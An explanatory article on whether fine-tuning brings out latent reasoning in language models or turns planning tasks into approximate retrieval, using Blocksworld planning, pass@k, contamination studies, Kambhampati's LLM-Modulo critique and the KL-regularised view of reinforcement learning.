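# Whether fine-tuning unlocks latent reasoning in language models or turns tasks into retrieval

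## What fine-tuning, reasoning and retrieval mean in this debate

A language model is a neural network that learns to continue text. Its developers first train it on trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages, books and code, and then train it further on narrower material. This further training is loosely called fine-tuning. It often turns a model that fails at mathematics, logic puzzles or planning into one that mostly succeeds, and researchers disagree about why. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, attributes much of the success to what he calls approximate retrieval, in which the model rebuilds a likely answer from patterns in its training data without working it out or guaranteeing that it is correct. Other researchers think fine-tuning makes a model reliably use an ability it already had (elicitation), and still others think it can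 give a model an ability it lacked (acquisition).

Retrieval is a claim about what a model has learned, while elicitation and acquisition are claims about when the model learned it. A model could have stored the answers it retrieves in the first month of training or in the last week, and it could have learned a general procedure at either time.

### The stages of training

Pretraining comes first. The developers take a text $x_1, \dots, x_T$ and adjust the model's parameters $\theta$ to make each token more probable given the tokens before it. In the notation of *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), the quantity to maximise, averaged over all the texts, is

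$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}).$$

In pretraining, every token provides a training signal, whether or not the text is true. A wrong proof on a forum changes the model's parameters just as a correct one does. The training text also includes answer keys, worked solutions and textbook chapters on planning, so it is hard to say what a pretrained model has not seen.

Mid-training usually keeps this objective and changes the data. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) describes it as a bridge between the broad text of pretraining and the tasks that come later. The clearest public record of mid-training is *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), which documents every stage of an open family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. The team pretrained the models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens,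 then mid-trained them on 100 billion that deliberately included instructions with answers and long passages of worked reasoning. They also compared two mid-training runs of equal size. Before any post-training, the run with this material scored 48.7 on their mathematics tests, and the run without it scored 43.1.

A "base model" is a model before post-training, so it has often been through mid-training, and its training data may include a great deal of step-by-step reasoning written by other models. Evidence that an ability was "already in the base model" therefore does not show that it came from ordinary web text.

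Post-training covers all training after that. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers supply a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, and the model learns to reproduce the answer, including any worked steps. The objective is the same sum of log-probabilities, but only over the tokens of $y$, conditional on $x$. It doesn't reward a different solution that is also correct.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes its own attempts instead of being given a solution, and an automatic check marks them. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, write the reward as $r = V(x, y)$, where the verifier $V$ returns 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is not. Training raises the expected value of $r$ by making the tokens of successful attempts more probable and those of failed attempts less probable.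 In this basic form, the verifier checks only the final answer, so an attempt that reaches the right answer by bad reasoning earns the same reward as a sound one. Some developers add another stage between SFT and RLVR. Ettinger and colleagues, for example, use preference tuning, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a current version of the whole sequence. Reflection pretrained the model on 23.8 trillion tokens, mid-trained it on a mixture heavy in code and science, and ran a short SFT phase to teach formats and seed reasoning behaviour. It then spent four weeks on reinforcement learning, in which the model produced over 100 million attempts. Reflection collected several million tasks and kept nearly one million. It discarded those the model nearly always failed or nearly always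 solved, because the algorithm compares attempts at the same task, and attempts that all earn the same reward provide no training signal.

RLVR can only reinforce successes that the model sometimes produces, which is the simplest argument that it elicits abilities the model already has. But the model changes during training, and skills strengthened early in the run may let it solve tasks it could not solve at the start. The need for occasional success therefore does not settle on its own whether the final ability existed before training.

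### One planning problem in full

Planning is a convenient domain for following this debate because a program can check every answer. The standard toy domain is Blocksworld, in which a hand moves blocks around a table. Much of this literature uses *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark built around Blocksworld. The hand has four actions: pick up a block from the table, put one down on the table, stack a block on another, or unstack a block from another. It can hold only one block at a time, and it can lift or cover a block only if nothing is already on it.

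In a planning problem with three blocks, C sits on A, and A and B sit on the table. The goal is to have A on B and B on C. The shortest plan has six actions.

| Step | Action | Situation afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack C from A | Hand holds C; A and B on the table |
| 2 | Put down C | All three blocks on the table |
| 3 | Pick up B | Hand holds B; A and C on the table |
| 4 | Stack B on C | B on C; A on the table |
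| 5 | Pick up A | Hand holds A; B on C |
| 6 | Stack A on B | A on B, B on C |

This problem is called the Sussman anomaly, after Gerald Sussman, who described it in his doctoral work in the 1970s. Planning programs of the time that handled one subgoal after another had trouble with it. If such a program tries to get A onto B first, it moves C to the table and stacks A on B, but then has to take A off again to put B on C. Starting with B on C is no better, because C is still on A, which leaves A under two blocks. The working plan interleaves the subgoals by moving C off A to the table, putting B on C, and then stacking A on B.

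To hand such a problem to a program, researchers write it in PDDL, the standard formal language for planning. A domain file lists the facts that can hold and the actions that change them. A problem file lists the objects, the facts that hold at the start, and the goal. Here is the stacking action:

```
(:action stack
  :parameters (?x ?y)
  :precondition (and (holding ?x) (clear ?y))
  :effect (and (on ?x ?y) (clear ?x) (handempty)
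               (not (holding ?x)) (not (clear ?y))))
```

The precondition for stacking block x on block y is that the hand is holding x and nothing is on y. The effects list what becomes true and what stops being true. Language models can also take the problem in English, and *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) reports that ordinary chat models did better that way, even though English can be more ambiguous.

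A plan checker simulates the plan. The usual one is VAL, which Richard Howey, Derek Long and Maria Fox published in 2004. It starts from the initial facts, tests the first action's preconditions, applies its effects, and then does the same for the next action in the new situation. If a precondition is false when its action comes up, the plan is inexecutable. If every action runs but part of the goal is false at the end, the plan does not reach the goal. The program that put A on B too early can fail either way. If its plan stops there, it does not reach the goal, because B is not on C. If the next action is to pick up B, the checker rejects that action because B is not clear.

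VAL does not need a reference solution, so any plan that works passes, even an inefficient one. In an example from Valmeekam and colleagues, GPT-4 could have reached the goal in four actions by moving a yellow block off an orange one and stacking the orange block on a red one. It also moved the red block from a blue one to the table, which the goal did not require, and the six-action plan still passed. The valid plan rate is the share of plans that pass. It measures whether the plans work, but not how the model arrived at them.

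Researchers try to test that separate matter through obfuscation, replacing the meaningful names in a problem with arbitrary ones while leaving its structure alone. PlanBench does this with misleading words or random strings. In the misleading vocabulary, which *On the Limit of Language Models as Planning Formalizers* (2024) reproduces, a clear block has "province", a block on the table has "planet", a held block has "pain", an empty hand is "harmony", and a block "craves" the block beneath it. The three-block problem now reads: object c craves object a, objects a and b have planet, objects b and c have province, and there is harmony. The goal is to make a crave b and b crave c. The solution is to feast c from a, succumb c, attack b, overcome b from c, attack a, and overcome a from b.

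Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) explain in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* that renaming the terms in a planning problem preserves every possible move and every shortest plan, so if a model's success rate changes, the names must be responsible. A conventional planner performs identically on both versions. But renaming doesn't hide the problem's structure, and a model that has seen many planning problems can sometimes recognise a renamed one from its structure alone.

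### What a model learned, and when

Suppose a fine-tuned model gives the correct six actions for the three-block problem. It could have produced them in at least four ways. It may have stored this exact answer. It may have stored the answer to a similar problem, say with red, green and blue blocks, and swapped the names. It may have a procedure that works throughout Blocksworld, such as putting every block on the table and then building each tower from the bottom up. Or it may have a procedure that works across domains, such as tracking which facts hold after each action and searching for a sequence that ends in the goal.

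The Blocksworld procedure gives exactly the six actions in the table for this problem. It also gives GPT-4's plan, including the wasted moves, but one plan is far too little evidence to show that GPT-4 was following the procedure. The procedure is useless for a problem about trucks and parcels.

Whether a model learned to reason or to retrieve is a separate question from when it learned to do so. All eight of the training histories below end in the same correct plan.

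| What produces the plan | Present before fine-tuning | Gained in fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| A stored answer | A textbook in the pretraining data had the problem and its plan; the base model recalled it but wandered off topic | The plan was one of the SFT examples |
| An adapted case | The base model could already swap the names in a textbook plan, but seldom did so | The SFT examples had the same arrangement in other colours |
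| A procedure for Blocksworld | The base model followed "table first, then build" in one attempt out of fifty | RLVR on block problems built up the procedure from simpler moves |
| A procedure across domains | The base model could track facts and search in any domain, but usually guessed instead | Training on many domains produced a search that the base model never carried out |

The left column is elicitation and the right column is acquisition. The top two rows are retrieval in the sense of Kambhampati's critique. So "fine-tuning only elicits" and "fine-tuning only teaches retrieval" can both be true or both be false, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other. The Sussman anomaly has been a textbook example for decades, so a correct answer to it gives almost no evidence about which row applies.

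Retrieval and reasoning can overlap. A person doing long division recalls a procedure and also reasons with it. Almost any answer can be classed as retrieval if using a recalled procedure counts as retrieval, or as reasoning if adapting an answer counts as reasoning. That part of the debate is about definitions, but experiments can test whether a model trained on problems with four blocks can also solve problems with forty blocks, or with trucks.

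### Counting successes over many attempts

Finding out what a model could do before fine-tuning requires a way to detect abilities it seldom uses. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. At k = 1 this is ordinary accuracy, but when k is in the hundreds, it also counts problems the model solves only rarely. Yue and colleagues use pass@k to compare a base model with the same model after RLVR. They reason that if training adds ability, the trained model should still solve more problems when both get many attempts. Researchers disagree about whether pass@k supports this inference.

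Drawing exactly k answers per problem gives a noisy figure. Evaluators therefore draw a larger number n, count the c correct ones, and compute

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}},$$

which they then average over the problems. The denominator counts the ways to choose k answers out of n, and the numerator counts the choices that contain no correct answer. The fraction is thus the chance that a random choice of k misses every success. Suppose 2 plans out of 200 pass the checker. Then pass@1 is 1%, and pass@100 is $1 - \frac{100 \times 99}{200 \times 199}$, or about 75%.

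A figure like that can reflect a real but unreliable ability, or luck. In mathematics a model can write nonsense and still end on the right number, so Yue and colleagues read through the reasoning behind correct answers to some of the hardest problems they tested. Guessing can also solve small planning problems. The six-action plan for the three-block problem has 2, 3, 3, 3, 2 and 2 legal moves at its successive steps. A program that used only the rules of Blocksworld and chose among legal moves at random would have a 1 in 216 chance of producing the plan on each attempt. It would find the plan in over 99% of cases at k = 1,024, a number of attempts that Yue and colleagues treat as practical. Random success becomes much less likely as problems grow, so large-k results are stronger evidence of ability on problems with long answers.

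### In-domain tests, transfer tests and contamination

An in-domain test uses new problems of the kind the model trained on. In *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024), the training set has 4,000 problems per domain with plans of 3 to 16 actions, and one group of test problems has the same spread of plan lengths but repeats no training problem. A good score on such a test is evidence that the model isn't retrieving stored answers, but only weak evidence that it isn't adapting cases from training, because new problems can be very close to old ones. For example, three blocks can be arranged on a table in only 13 ways, and many pairs of problems differ only in the blocks' names.

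A transfer test uses a kind of problem that the training did not include. Zhang and colleagues run two such tests, using arithmetic problems that they generate from a diagram of which quantity depends on which. To test depth, meaning whether a procedure extends to longer problems, they train a model on problems with 2 to 10 operations and test it on problems with up to 20. To test breadth, meaning whether the procedure depends on the wording, they keep the diagram and change the story from animals in a zoo to teachers in a school.

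When a model improves at a task its training "did not include", it matters whether the task was missing from one stage of training or from all of them. For most of Reflection's reinforcement learning run, the tasks involved no web search. Yet between 27% and 83% of the way through, the model's score on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, rose from 50.1 to 57.9. The earlier SFT phase, however, had drawn on every training domain, including web search. The result is good evidence that practice on mathematics and code can help with search, but we can't tell from it whether the run created a skill or strengthened one that SFT had begun to teach.

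Contamination is the presence of test problems or their answers in a model's training data. It complicates both questions, because a model that has stored an answer can appear to be using a procedure, and an answer stored in pretraining can look like latent ability. Contamination is also common. Ettinger and colleagues searched their mid-training sources and found complete validation and test sets of well-known benchmarks, often embedded in templates. They then trained with and without the contaminated data. Contamination clearly inflated scores on some benchmarks, including DROP, a reading test, but scores on others did not change. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, had leaked in full, yet the model did better on it after training on the cleaned data. A leak is therefore a reason to suspect a score, but its effect has to be measured.

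In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) reran the official mid-training of a one-billion-parameter model, adding one document from each of 7,814 matched pairs. A single exposure made each token of a previously unseen document about 2% more probable on average. For scientific papers, the effect grew almost in proportion to the number of exposures, up to 32. After the full official post-training, 89% of the average effect remained. This makes it hard to assume that fine-tuning erases the effects of earlier exposure, although the study measured document probabilities in one small model, not benchmark scores.

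Filters don't catch every test problem in the training data. Reflection compares training samples with test problems by their overlapping runs of seven characters, but concedes in its report that paraphrases, translations and short questions inside long documents can slip through. The alternative is to write new problems. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, generated 45 new tasks for each of their eight planning domains. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) adds a new obfuscation made of random strings, in case the published one was already in the training data. New tasks prevent a model from reusing stored answers, but they don't show what else about the domain was in its training data. Zhang and colleagues know what their base models have seen because they train them from scratch on data they generated themselves, with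 separate portions for each stage. This setup is less realistic, since the models have 100 million parameters and are trained only on synthetic arithmetic.

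## The view that fine-tuning turns planning into retrieval

Kambhampati (2024) bases his case in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* on the fact that outsiders rarely know what a commercial model has trained on. He compares testing a model to asking a job applicant why manhole covers are round. The first applicants to hear the question had to work out an answer. Now that it appears in banks of interview questions, a good answer mostly shows that the applicant has studied them. A language model has trained on far more material than any applicant could study, so its correct answers are weaker evidence of reasoning.

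### Knowing about planning and making a plan

Kambhampati describes a language model as a giant "non-veridical" memory, meaning its output may be false. He calls its retrieval approximate because, unlike a database, the model can't guarantee an exact copy of its training data. He attributes both the creativity and the hallucinations of these models to this inexact retrieval. In his sense, a model that combines pieces of five old plans into a new one is still retrieving.

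He also borrows the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's terms "System 1" for fast, automatic responses and "System 2" for slow, deliberate thought. He argues that language models resemble System 1, while planning often requires the deliberate search of System 2.

According to Kambhampati, many papers report that models can plan because the papers often test only one of the two parts of planning. A planner needs to know the actions, their effects and the usual recipes, and it also has to assemble that knowledge into a plan whose steps don't interfere with one another. Models have a great deal of the knowledge. A model asked for a wedding plan will list the venue, the caterer and the invitations in a sensible order, and nobody follows the list literally enough to discover that two steps conflict. The three-block problem is difficult only because its steps can conflict.

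His group tested this explanation by grading GPT-4's plans under looser rules. Under one of them, the checker ignores everything that an action makes false. Stacking A on B then leaves B clear, so the hasty plan (C to the table, A onto B, B onto C) passes. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) reports that the model's guesses did better without such interactions, as the explanation predicts. But *Can LLMs Reason & Plan?* (Kambhampati, 2024), the slides for a talk that April, adds that about a quarter of the plans still missed the goal when the checker ignored preconditions too. Interactions therefore can't account for every failure, and some plans evidently left out actions that the goal required under any rules.

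### The compilation claim

Kambhampati's 2024 essay describes supervised fine-tuning on solved planning problems as one of two popular ways to "nudge" a model into planning. He writes that his group's "limited experiments" showed no significant improvement, but concedes that with more data and effort "the quality of LLM guesses may well improve". He denies that this improvement would show planning. He argues that such fine-tuning only converts the task "into a memory-based approximate retrieval", and he likens this to the way people turn System 2 work into System 1 recall. In the slides he describes it as compiling "someone's system 2 to your system 1". For Blocksworld, that someone is usually a conventional planning program that searches for the solutions and supplies them.

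The slides also satirise the practice through an imagined researcher who gets a planner, makes up a trillion Blocksworld problems, has the planner solve them all and fine-tunes GPT-4 on the results. GPT-4 then guesses the answer to the one problem that needed solving, which the planner could have solved at the outset. If the guess is right, the researcher writes a conference paper about the effectiveness of synthetic data.

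*On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) reports an experiment that fine-tuned GPT-3 (the Davinci version) with OpenAI's default settings. According to the slides, the data were 1,000 Blocksworld problems with their plans, 800 for training and 200 for validation. The fine-tuned model solved 122 of 600 test problems, or about 20%. GPT-4 solved about 34% without any fine-tuning. An instruction-tuned relative of GPT-3 solved 9% after seeing one worked example, so fine-tuning may have helped Davinci noticeably, although a different model is a poor baseline. The experiment covered one old model and one small training set, so it is weak evidence of what larger efforts could achieve. Other groups have since fine-tuned planners on far more data.

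Kambhampati's claim doesn't depend on this result, however. He expects that scores may rise, and the compilation claim is his interpretation of such a rise. It therefore needs support other than low scores, and he offers an analogy with 3-SAT, a logic puzzle. The task is to decide whether some choice of true and false for a set of variables satisfies every condition on a list, where each condition mentions three variables. Random puzzles nearly always have a solution when there are few conditions per variable and nearly never when there are many, with a sharp switch in between. A learner trained on an enormous number of these puzzles could discover the Davis–Putnam procedure, a systematic method for deciding them, but Kambhampati thinks it more likely to discover that the ratio of conditions to variables usually predicts the answer.

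The example shows that high accuracy can come from a shortcut, but it applies only partly to planning. One ratio can predict the yes-or-no answer to a 3-SAT problem, whereas no comparable statistic produces six actions in the right order. A planning shortcut would have to be more complex, such as adapting a similar plan, and the more adaptation it involved, the more it would resemble a method of planning.

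### LLM-Modulo: a guesser with a checker

Kambhampati proposes using a model to suggest plans without assuming they are correct. In LLM-Modulo, the model proposes a plan and outside programs, called critics, test it. For example, if the plan checker VAL rejects a plan because a block is not clear, the system sends that error back to the model as a new prompt, and the model tries again. A critic's feedback can be as brief as "try again", or it can list every error or even suggest a repair.

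The system is sound, meaning that it never returns a plan that breaks the rules, as long as the critics responsible for correctness are sound and have an accurate description of the domain. But it finds a plan only if the model proposes a correct one. Models can also help to write the description of the domain, which a human expert then corrects, and they can judge matters of style. Kambhampati and his co-authors keep people out of the repeated prompting, however, because someone who knows the answer and keeps asking the model to reconsider may be doing the planning. They call this the Clever Hans effect, after the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language.

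Kambhampati and colleagues report that with up to 15 rounds of feedback from VAL, the share of Blocksworld problems solved rose to 82%. It reached 70% in Logistics, a domain about delivering packages, but only about 10% in the misleadingly renamed version of Blocksworld, because the model seldom proposed anything close to a working plan. These figures are for GPT-4 and VAL together, and one success in 15 tries is enough, so 82% does not measure GPT-4's own planning ability.

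The co-authors concede that a conventional planner can be orders of magnitude more efficient on any problem it can express, but they defend LLM-Modulo for problems it can't. One example is a travel-planning benchmark with constraints in ordinary English, such as a budget or a wish for varied attractions. The best earlier prompting strategies with GPT-3.5-Turbo had succeeded on 0.7% of requests. Adding critics, with up to ten rounds of feedback, raised performance about sixfold, though most requests remained unsolved.

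### Moving the checker into training

The 2024 paper also contains an early form of the later argument. It rejects the idea that a model can improve by generating plans, critiquing them itself and training on the results, because the model's critiques are unreliable. It adds that plans approved by an external critic would make better training data. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards works on much the same principle.

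Kambhampati, Kaya Stechly and Karthik Valmeekam extended the account to these newer models in *(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?* (2025). They separate the gains due to extra computation when a question arrives, such as sampling many answers and choosing among them, from the gains due to training on attempts that a checker has approved. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller version. Ordinary fine-tuning uses pairs of problem and solution. The newer training adds a reasoning trace to each pair, and the paper describes it as "compiling the signal from the verifier into the model parameters". LLM-Modulo uses the checker every time it runs, whereas a model trained on the checker's past verdicts produces guesses without it.

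The verdicts concern the final answer, so nothing in this training requires the trace to be a valid argument. Kambhampati and his co-authors suggest, as a speculation, that the trace works as an addition to the prompt. For a task $T$ there may be some extra text $PA$ for which

$$P\big(\text{Sol}(\text{LLM}(T + PA),\, T)\big) > P\big(\text{Sol}(\text{LLM}(T),\, T)\big),$$

where $\text{LLM}(x)$ is the model's continuation of $x$ and $\text{Sol}(y, T)$ means that $y$ solves $T$. In words, the model is more likely to solve the task with the extra text in front of it. Training would then teach the model to write a helpful $PA$ for each task, whether or not a person could follow it. They cite experiments in which models trained on traces from the wrong problems still gave correct answers. On this view the trace may bring an unfamiliar problem closer to problems from training, where the model's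 guesses are better.

In a 2026 interview for Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Kambhampati compared the trace to mumbling words to oneself to jog the memory. He placed what the models do "somewhere in the middle" between pattern matching and reasoning, though closer to pattern matching. "Most of the time they probably are not learning the algorithm," he said. His position was stronger in 2024, when he saw no compelling reason to believe that language models reason or plan at all. He accepts the models' results but disputes the explanations for them. He said "We are in wondrous times" about an OpenAI model's solution to the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics.

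### Does the training method rule out planning?

Part of the 2024 argument is theoretical. Kambhampati and colleagues point out that a model spends about the same time on each token, and they argue that such a system "cannot possibly be doing principled reasoning on its own". For example, no program can correctly answer every question about whether a statement follows from a set of axioms in first-order logic in finite time. Yet a model asked for a yes or no answer to such a question replies as quickly as it would to any other.

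The argument from fixed computation per token applies to one-word answers to questions of unlimited difficulty, but not to Blocksworld. A model can solve Blocksworld problems by putting every block on the table and then building the towers, which takes at most four actions per block and little computation to choose each action. Longer problems have longer plans, so the model generates more tokens and does more computation. A system with a fixed amount of computation per token could therefore follow this procedure and pass VAL every time. The argument applies more strongly to finding the shortest plan for a large problem, which isn't needed to pass VAL.

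Models that write a long trace before answering weaken the argument further, since they can spend more tokens on a harder problem. The 2024 paper anticipates this in a footnote, which says that step-by-step prompts or training change the nature of the original prompt or training. That is true, but it limits the argument to a kind of model that developers have since moved beyond. The 2026 paper gives a better reply by reporting an experiment in which a small model trained on difficult mazes often wrote extremely long traces for a maze with no walls. A longer trace therefore did not mean that the problem needed more work.

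Kambhampati also calls language models "n-gram models on steroids". An n-gram model counts which word followed each sequence of n − 1 words in its training text. He estimates that GPT-3.5 predicts each token from about 3,000 earlier ones. Almost no passage of that length occurs twice, so a table of counts would be useless, and the network must compute its prediction in some more general way. Training rewards correct predictions, however the network computes them. If the text contains many solved planning problems, a network that could work out plans would predict it better than one that could only imitate their style. Training might never produce such a network, and the 3-SAT example is a reason to suspect that it often won't, but only experiments can settle the question.

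### Guarantees, and whether people would pass

The scope of Kambhampati's conclusion depends on what he means by reasoning. In an earlier version of the essay, published in Communications of the ACM in 2023, he asked whether models "can actually do reasoning". In the 2024 version, the wording is "principled reasoning". In both, he doesn't count finding a shortcut as reasoning unless the solver can "establish from first principles" that it is correct.

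If the standard for reasoning is never being wrong, people fail it too. For the February 2023 draft of *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, 50 participants each tried one randomly chosen Blocksworld problem after practising on an example. Most produced a valid plan, but some did not, and nobody concludes that those people can't reason. Of language models, people and conventional planners, only the planners meet that standard, and only on problems written in their input language.

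A more plausible reading is that a reasoner must be able to check its own work. Kambhampati's group had GPT-4 colour the nodes of graphs so that no two connected nodes shared a colour, and then had it judge proposed colourings. It was no better at judging than at solving. When it reviewed its own answers, its score fell, because it rejected correct colourings and moved on to wrong ones. GPT-4 failed by this reasonable standard, but the result can't establish a permanent limit, because it covers one model from 2023, before developers trained models at scale against automatic checkers.

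He also replies to the comparison with people by citing a small study, described in the slides, in which all five participants solved a Blocksworld problem with misleading names. They received $10 and were promised another $15 if they succeeded. "Humans have a System 2," he says, and though they don't often want to use it, they will if someone pays them. The study does show that people can set the familiar names aside and work from the rules, but with only five people solving one problem each, it doesn't show how reliably people would solve the 600 problems that GPT-4 faced.

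In the 2026 paper, Kambhampati and colleagues set a different and more useful test, which is whether the prompt and the trace lead to the solution by logically sound steps. They disclaim any interest in whether models reason as people do. A person or machine that sometimes makes mistakes could still pass this test.

### Is a compiled skill the same as retrieval?

Kambhampati's essay uses the phrase "memorization/compilation", which obscures the most important difference between the two: whether they work on new inputs. A compiler translates a program into a faster form that gives the same result for every input. If training compiled a Blocksworld planner into a model in that sense, the model would have a planner. Similarly, someone who has practised long division until it is automatic can still divide numbers they have never seen. A table of stored results is also fast, but it covers only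 the inputs in the table.

One experiment in the slides shows how hard it is to separate planning from retrieval. Without any fine-tuning, the researchers prompted a model with two worked examples of a very simple task, building a single tower in alphabetical order from blocks that all start on the table. The example they reproduce has three blocks and a plan of four actions. The model then solved all 12 test problems, and 59 of 60 on the reverse task, taking a tower apart. The problems had between 4 and 15 blocks. Kambhampati finds this unsurprising, since models "are great at mimicking patterns". But a 15-block tower takes 28 actions, which the model could not have retrieved from a stored four-action plan. It was following something like the rule "take the next letter and stack it". Kambhampati also reports that broader advice, which would have worked for towers in any order, failed to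 generalise. So the model had a procedure that covered very few problems. Researchers can measure how far such a procedure extends, which matters more than whether to call it a pattern or an algorithm.

He answers this objection by drawing on case-based planning, an older branch of AI in which a program retrieves the most relevant old plan and modifies it for the new problem. He suggests that a language model does something similar but assembles the case on demand. If he is right, flexible behaviour alone doesn't show that the model has an algorithm. That is fair, but a program that modifies cases well enough to handle any problem in a domain would deserve to be called a planner, whatever its method.

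The slogan about "someone's system 2" fits training on checker rewards less well than it fits supervised fine-tuning. In supervised fine-tuning the worked solutions come from someone else, often a search program, but in reinforcement learning the model writes its own. The 2026 paper argues that the common version of this training shares the final reward equally among all the tokens of an attempt, which brings it close to supervised fine-tuning on the model's own filtered output. That may be right about the algorithm, but the model still found the solutions being compiled, and the outside checker only selected among them. The same paper quotes a dictum attributed to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, that intelligence is shifting the test part of generate-and-test into the generate part. By that definition, compiling the checker into the model would make it more intelligent.

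### What would count against the view

The 2024 remark about fine-tuning is hard to refute as it stands, because low scores would count as an inability to plan and higher scores as retrieval. Other parts of the theory can be tested. If models retrieve, success should depend on how familiar a problem looks and hardly at all on how much computation it requires. Kambhampati makes this point in the slides when he says that models guess as quickly at undecidable questions as at easy ones, with no guarantee of correctness in either case. Disguising the names in a problem should lower scores, and it did for GPT-4. Feedback from a checker should help little once the names are disguised, and Kambhampati counts the poor result on renamed Blocksworld as further evidence for retrieval.

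Each of those tests could have produced the opposite result, and could still do so with a newer model. The strongest evidence against the retrieval view would be a fine-tuned model that stayed accurate on freshly disguised problems, at lengths well beyond any in its training, and in a domain absent from every stage of that training. Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google, described a similar standard to Quanta Magazine, saying that a system should apply an algorithm reliably, whatever one calls it.

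Kambhampati could still reply that the model had seen similar problems in training. He accepts in his essay that a model with enough fine-tuning may not need to assemble a plan if it has already seen "a case that pretty much corresponds to the problem". Nobody outside the company can rule that out for a commercial model with secret training data. The reply loses its force when researchers control the training data and can measure how far each test problem is from the nearest training example. His 2026 position, that models are somewhere between pattern matching and reasoning, needs this measurement too, because "closer to pattern matching" gives no definite prediction until someone specifies how quickly accuracy should fall as that distance grows.

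## The view that fine-tuning brings out ability the base model already has

Other researchers think that fine-tuned models can reason, and that fine-tuning mainly gets them to use what they had already learned. The idea comes from work on chatbots. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter base model on only 1,000 prompts and responses, three quarters of them from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow. Crowd workers rated its answers as equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons. *LIMA* presents this as strong support for its "superficial alignment hypothesis", which holds that a model learns its knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely during pretraining" and that alignment (here, training it to be a helpful assistant) teaches it which format to use. The test prompts mostly asked for things like advice, trip plans and stories, so the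 result is weak evidence about problems with a checkable answer.

*LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) extended the hypothesis to mathematics. The researchers started with tens of millions of problems, removed those that existing models solved too easily, and kept 817, each with a detailed solution. A model fine-tuned on these scored 57.1% on AIME, an invitational exam for strong American high-school students, and 94.8% on MATH, a large set of competition problems. Earlier models trained on about 100 times as much data scored 6.5% and 59.2%. The researchers propose that the number of examples a model needs depends less on the task's difficulty than on how completely pretraining covered the relevant knowledge and how well the examples show how to use it.

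Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, had similar success with 1,000 problems with reasoning traces. Adding the word "Wait" whenever the model was about to stop raised its AIME score from 50% to 57%.

A thousand examples can't contain much mathematics, so nearly all of these models' mathematical knowledge must have come from earlier training. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) draws the stronger conclusion that reasoning ability is "latent in pretrained weights". The s1 experiment doesn't show that, because it started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which had already gone through post-training. The traces also came from stronger models, at first Google's Gemini and in a later version DeepSeek-R1 (*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, 2026). The examples may have taught the model a habit of working at length and checking each step, even if it already knew every fact it needed.

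The hypothesis has since proved hard to test. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) objects that the small-data studies show only that superficial methods work to a certain degree. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) points out that supporters have relied on different kinds of evidence (few examples, few changed parameters, or a good prompt with no training at all), while critics have exploited undefined terms such as "knowledge" and "capabilities". The paper proposes a more precise definition based on algorithmic information theory, which measures complexity by program length.

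### Reinforcement learning as reweighting

For RLVR there is a more exact argument that training only redistributes probability among answers the base model could already give. Let $p(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the base model answers problem $x$ with the text $y$, reasoning included. Training looks for a new distribution $\pi$ that earns a high reward $r$ without moving too far from $p$. It maximises

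$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{p(y \mid x)}.$$

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much $\pi$ differs from $p$. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two are identical. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. To find the maximum, define

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

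where $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for $p$ and substituting it into the objective gives

$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, so the best $\pi$ makes the second term zero, which means $\pi = \pi^*$. The ideal trained model is therefore the base model with each answer's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescaled.

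When the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, a base model that succeeds with probability $s$ ends up succeeding with probability

$$s' = \frac{s\, e^{1/\beta}}{s\, e^{1/\beta} + 1 - s}.$$

With $\beta = 0.2$, the multiplier is $e^5$, or about 148. A success rate of 1% becomes 1.48 / (1.48 + 0.99), or about 60%. A rate of 1 in 10,000 becomes only 1.5%, and a rate of zero doesn't change. Correct answers also keep their proportions to one another, so lucky guesses become more likely by the same factor as sound derivations. As $\beta$ shrinks, the ideal model approaches one that samples from the base model and discards every wrong answer, which would be far more reliable but would produce no new solutions.

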